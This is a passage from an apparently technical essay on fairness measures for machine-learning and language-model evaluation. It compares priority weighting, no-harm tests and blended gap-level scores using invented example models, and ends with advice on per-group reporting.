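| E | 74.9 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 74.5 |

A beats B in every column except the last, where they tie. The ranking of A and C depends on ρ, with C overtaking A when ρ falls below about −7.5. But E doesn't overtake D until ρ falls to about −160, so someone can give the worst-off group high priority without accepting the maximin implication that half a point for Group 3 is worth 20 points for Group 1.

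A given ρ is easier to interpret through the trades it allows. In model A, a point for a user in Group 3 counts (90/70)^(1−ρ) times as much as a point for a user in Group 1, which is about 1.3 times at a ρ of 0, 4.5 times at −5 and nearly 200 times at −20. An evaluator could ask the people affected which of these trades they find acceptable and calculate ρ from their answers.

The answer applies only to one way of scoring. On a test with four options per question, guessing gets 25% right, so some evaluators would subtract 25 from every score. In model A, Group 1 would then have 65 points and Group 3 would have 45. At a ρ of −5, a point for Group 3 would count about nine times as much as a point for Group 1. That ratio is twice what it was before the subtraction, although the model and its users are the same.

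*A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) describes a rule partway between a floor and a priority weight, which combines the average with a penalty for anyone below a threshold. In a simple version for groups, the evaluator could subtract ten points from the average for each point that a group falls below 75, multiplied by the group's share of users. A would then score 76.5, C 79.75 and D 87.1. Leveling down still lowers the score, and a model with a group just below the threshold loses a little instead of failing outright. But the evaluator has to choose both the threshold and the size of the penalty, and the paper acknowledges that somebody still has to estimate the right form and parameters before anyone can use such a rule.

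### Whether the degree of priority matters in practice

Ding and colleagues ran experiments that give some idea of how much ρ matters. They had enough human labels for 20% of the comparisons between pairs of answers, and a language model guessed the rest. Each persona's score measured how accurate its labels were. They had to divide the human labels among the personas, so giving more to one left fewer for the others.

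Lowering ρ from 1 to −5 raised the average score of the worst-represented tenth of personas by only 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points. With ρ at 1, giving a randomly chosen tenth of personas twice the weight of the others raised that group's score by 9 to 10 points and gave it over a third of the labels, but it lowered the overall average and the score of the worst-represented tenth. Lowering ρ to −5 recovered some of those losses.

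The differences nearly disappeared once they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the labels. Across four combinations of ρ and extra weight, each measure of how well the model predicted preferences varied by at most 0.13 points on the two datasets they compared. People who disagreed about ρ would have ended up with almost the same model here. That may not hold when the candidates differ as much as A and C do, and the preferences in these datasets were synthetic.

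Ding and colleagues also prove that if some allocation of the labels meets a floor, or minimum average, for every group, then maximizing a weighted average with some fixed group weights can lead to such an allocation. An evaluator who finds it easier to name acceptable floors than weights could therefore start from the floors, at least for this kind of problem.

### No-harm tests

A no-harm test compares a new model with a baseline, group by group. Tan and colleagues state it as a condition on losses:

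average loss of the new model for group a ≤ average loss of the baseline for group a, for every group a.

With A as the baseline, only D passes the no-harm test. B fails because Group 1 loses ten points, so the test detects leveling down directly. It doesn't require a floor or a value for ρ, and anyone with both sets of group scores can apply it.

But C fails too, although Group 3 gains four points and Group 2 gains one. If D weren't attainable, the test would keep A no matter how small Group 1's loss or how large Group 3's gain. This is the main objection to such tests. If Group 1 does well because developers have spent most of their data and effort on it, the test protects that advantage as if Group 1 were entitled to it. Mittelstadt and colleagues, who reject most leveling down, still accept that removing an entrenched advantage can be justified when that is the only way for others to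 benefit. A strict no-harm test would also have blocked the multilingual models that Choudhury and Deshpande discuss, since training on many languages slightly lowers performance on the languages with the most data.

The test can also protect a badly served group. If E is the baseline, D fails because Group 3 would lose half a point, even though Group 1 would gain 20 points and Group 2 would gain 7. If B is the baseline, C passes easily. Whether the test allows C depends on whether the developer happened to release A or B first.

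This gives developers a reason to start from a weak baseline. Suppose a company has released B and now has D, but its customers also apply a 10-point gap cap. The company can release the damaged version of D, with scores of 84, 82 and 74, which passes the cap and harms nobody compared with B. But this version is 11 points worse for Group 1 than the undamaged D. Adding a no-harm test to a gap cap therefore prevents leveling down only relative to the baseline.

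The advertising simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* used a looser safeguard that held the total number of ad views at its original level. A comparable rule for language models would require that the average not fall. This rule would allow trades that a group-by-group test would block, but it has the same weakness. If the limit were A's average of 84.0, the developer of D could lower Group 1 from 95 to about 87.3 without breaking the rule.

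A better baseline is the best model the developer could have released. In their benchmark, Tan and colleagues looked for an ordinarily trained model close to a "utopia point", which combines the best score each group got from any of the ordinary models. For the five invented models, that point is 95, 82 and 74.5, and D is half a point away. With D as the baseline, the damaged version fails. But outsiders seldom know which other models a developer had.

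Any strict no-harm test can fail a model by chance. If a new model is exactly as good as the old one in each of 20 languages, its measured score will still fall in about half of them. In the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, validation and test data gave the same result for which groups a method helped or harmed in only 49 of 90 cases.

An evaluator could instead fail a model only for statistically significant losses, but a developer could then pass by testing on too few questions to detect them. A safer version requires the developer to show that no group's loss is likely to exceed a small margin, say two points.

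### Measures that blend gap and level

Some researchers prefer to keep a single measure of fairness but have it also account for how high the scores are. In *Fair Without Leveling Down*, Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023) start with a problem in differential fairness, a measure based on the ratio between the best and worst group scores. They compare two models, here called J and K. J scores 0.50 for its worst group and 0.60 for its best, while K scores 0.65 and 0.95. J rates as fairer under this measure because its scores are closer together, although K is better for both groups.

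Their replacement, α-intersectional fairness, is a weighted average of two terms, and lower values are supposed to mean a fairer model:

α × (1 − worst) + (1 − α) × (1 − best)/(1 − worst).

The first term is the worst group's shortfall from a perfect score. The second is meant to measure inequality, and α sets the balance between them. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend an α of 0.75 when mistakes harm some groups more than others or when data on disadvantaged groups are unreliable. They suggest 0.25 when the law requires similar outcomes, and 0.5 otherwise.

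As published, the second term makes a model look less fair as its groups become more equal. The term equals 1 when the two groups score the same and approaches 0 as the best group nears a perfect score. Raising J's worst group from 0.50 to 0.60 without changing the other group closes the gap, yet at an α of 0.5 the measure worsens from 0.65 to 0.70.

The published formula also doesn't fit the paper's account of J and K. Maheshwari and colleagues say that the preference between the models switches at an α of about 0.81. With the formula as published, K comes out fairer at every α. The switch appears only if the second term is 1 − (1 − best)/(1 − worst), which is 0.20 for J and 0.857 for K. The two totals are then equal when

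0.5α + 0.2(1 − α) = 0.35α + 0.857(1 − α),

which gives an α of 0.814. This corrected version treats equality as fairer, as the measure was meant to. But at the recommended α of 0.75, J gets 0.425 and K gets 0.477, so the measure still prefers the model that is worse for both groups.

The same thing happens with the five invented models. This table uses an α of 0.75, and lower values count as fairer.

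| Model | Published formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.308 | 0.392 |
| B | 0.392 | 0.308 |
| C | 0.349 | 0.291 |
| D | 0.243 | 0.397 |
| E | 0.436 | 0.196 |

The corrected formula ranks D last and puts B ahead of A, so it rewards pure leveling down. It does this at any α below 1, because the best group's score appears only in the inequality term. The published formula ranks the models in the same order as their averages, but only because it rewards inequality.

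A blended score can avoid rewarding leveling down if it gives the best-served group enough weight. Suppose the evaluator subtracts κ points from the average for each point of gap. Lowering Group 1's score by a point then lowers the average by 0.60 points but reduces the gap penalty by κ, so leveling down raises the blended score only if κ is above 0.60. At a κ of 0.5, A scores 74 and B scores 73. But if the best-served group were 5% of users, κ would have to stay below 0.05, and the gap would hardly affect the score.

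### What the intersectional benchmark found

Maheshwari and colleagues compared four fairness methods with ordinary training on celebrity photographs, tweets labeled for hate speech, and two sets of written answers, one about people's anxiety and the other about their ability with numbers. They defined the groups by combining up to four attributes, such as age, race, gender and country.

On the photographs, the best method improved the worst-served group's result by 0.26 over ordinary training when there was one attribute. With four attributes, only one method improved it at all, by 0.03. The gain probably shrank because each group has fewer training examples when there are more groups.

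They report that every method leveled down for some combination of dataset and metric. Their broad definition covers any method that did worse than ordinary training for either the best or the worst group, so it includes some trades in which the worst group gained and the best group lost.

A method called FairGrad gives a clearer example. On the photographs, it made results worse for both groups, raising the false positive rate from 8% to 14% for the best-served group and from 36% to 39% for the worst-served one. Differential fairness, the usual measure, still improved from 0.36 to 0.34, though the change was within the variation between runs.

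The new measure did flag this case, worsening from 0.31 to 0.40. But the reported results seem to come from the published formula, not the corrected one. For ordinary training on the tweets, the best and worst true positive rates were 0.96 and 0.77. At an α of 0.5, the published formula gives 0.20, which is the reported figure, and the corrected one gives 0.53. With FairGrad's average error rates, the corrected measure would have improved from about 0.57 to 0.52, so it would have missed the leveling down too. The finding that older measures can hide leveling down doesn't depend on either formula, because the losses are visible in the group scores.

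### What an evaluator should report

Comparing each group's scores before and after a change shows leveling down more reliably than any of these summary measures. *OxonFair* recommends that data scientists focus on each group's results, and its software shows the original and adjusted classifiers together by default. Language model evaluators can do the same by giving both versions the same questions and counting how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions per group.

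| Group | Before | After | Right answers lost | Right answers gained | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 86.0 | 60 | 20 | −4.0 ± 1.7 |
| 2 | 78.0 | 78.5 | 30 | 35 | +0.5 ± 1.6 |
| 3 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 28 | 32 | +0.4 ± 1.5 |

A reader given only the gap would see that it narrowed from 20 points to 15.6, but the table shows that nearly all of this came from Group 1's loss. Group 3 may have gained nothing or almost two points, and the evaluator would need more questions to find out.

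Using the same questions for both versions makes the intervals narrower. If b answers out of n went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, the standard error of the change is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. For Group 1 this gives an interval of ±1.7 points, while two separate sets of 1,000 questions would have given ±2.8. With 40 groups, about two of the 95% intervals would exclude zero even if nothing had changed. The evaluator should therefore widen the intervals to roughly 3.2 standard errors on each side instead of two.

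Sampling error can also make a model miss a floor that its true accuracy clears. If a model's true accuracy is 82% in each of 20 languages, and each language has 100 test questions, any one language has about a one-in-four chance of scoring below 80%. The chance that all 20 reach a floor of 80% is well under 1%. An evaluation report that uses a floor should therefore give the number of questions per group and say whether the evaluator chose the groups before seeing the scores.

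Some losses don't show up in accuracy, so a report on a language model should also give each group's wrong answers and refusals separately. For a system that distributes something, such as the ads for opportunities that *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* examined, the report should also give the total distributed.

The "before" scores should come from the version that existed just before the developer tried to narrow the gap. Comparing only public releases can make leveling down look like a necessary tradeoff. If a company releases A and then the damaged version of D, outsiders see Group 1 fall from 90 to 84 while Group 2 rises from 78 to 82 and Group 3 from 70 to 74. They would reasonably conclude that the other groups' gains required Group 1's loss. Only someone with the scores for the unreleased D could see that Groups 2 and 3 could have had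 the same gains while Group 1 rose to 95.
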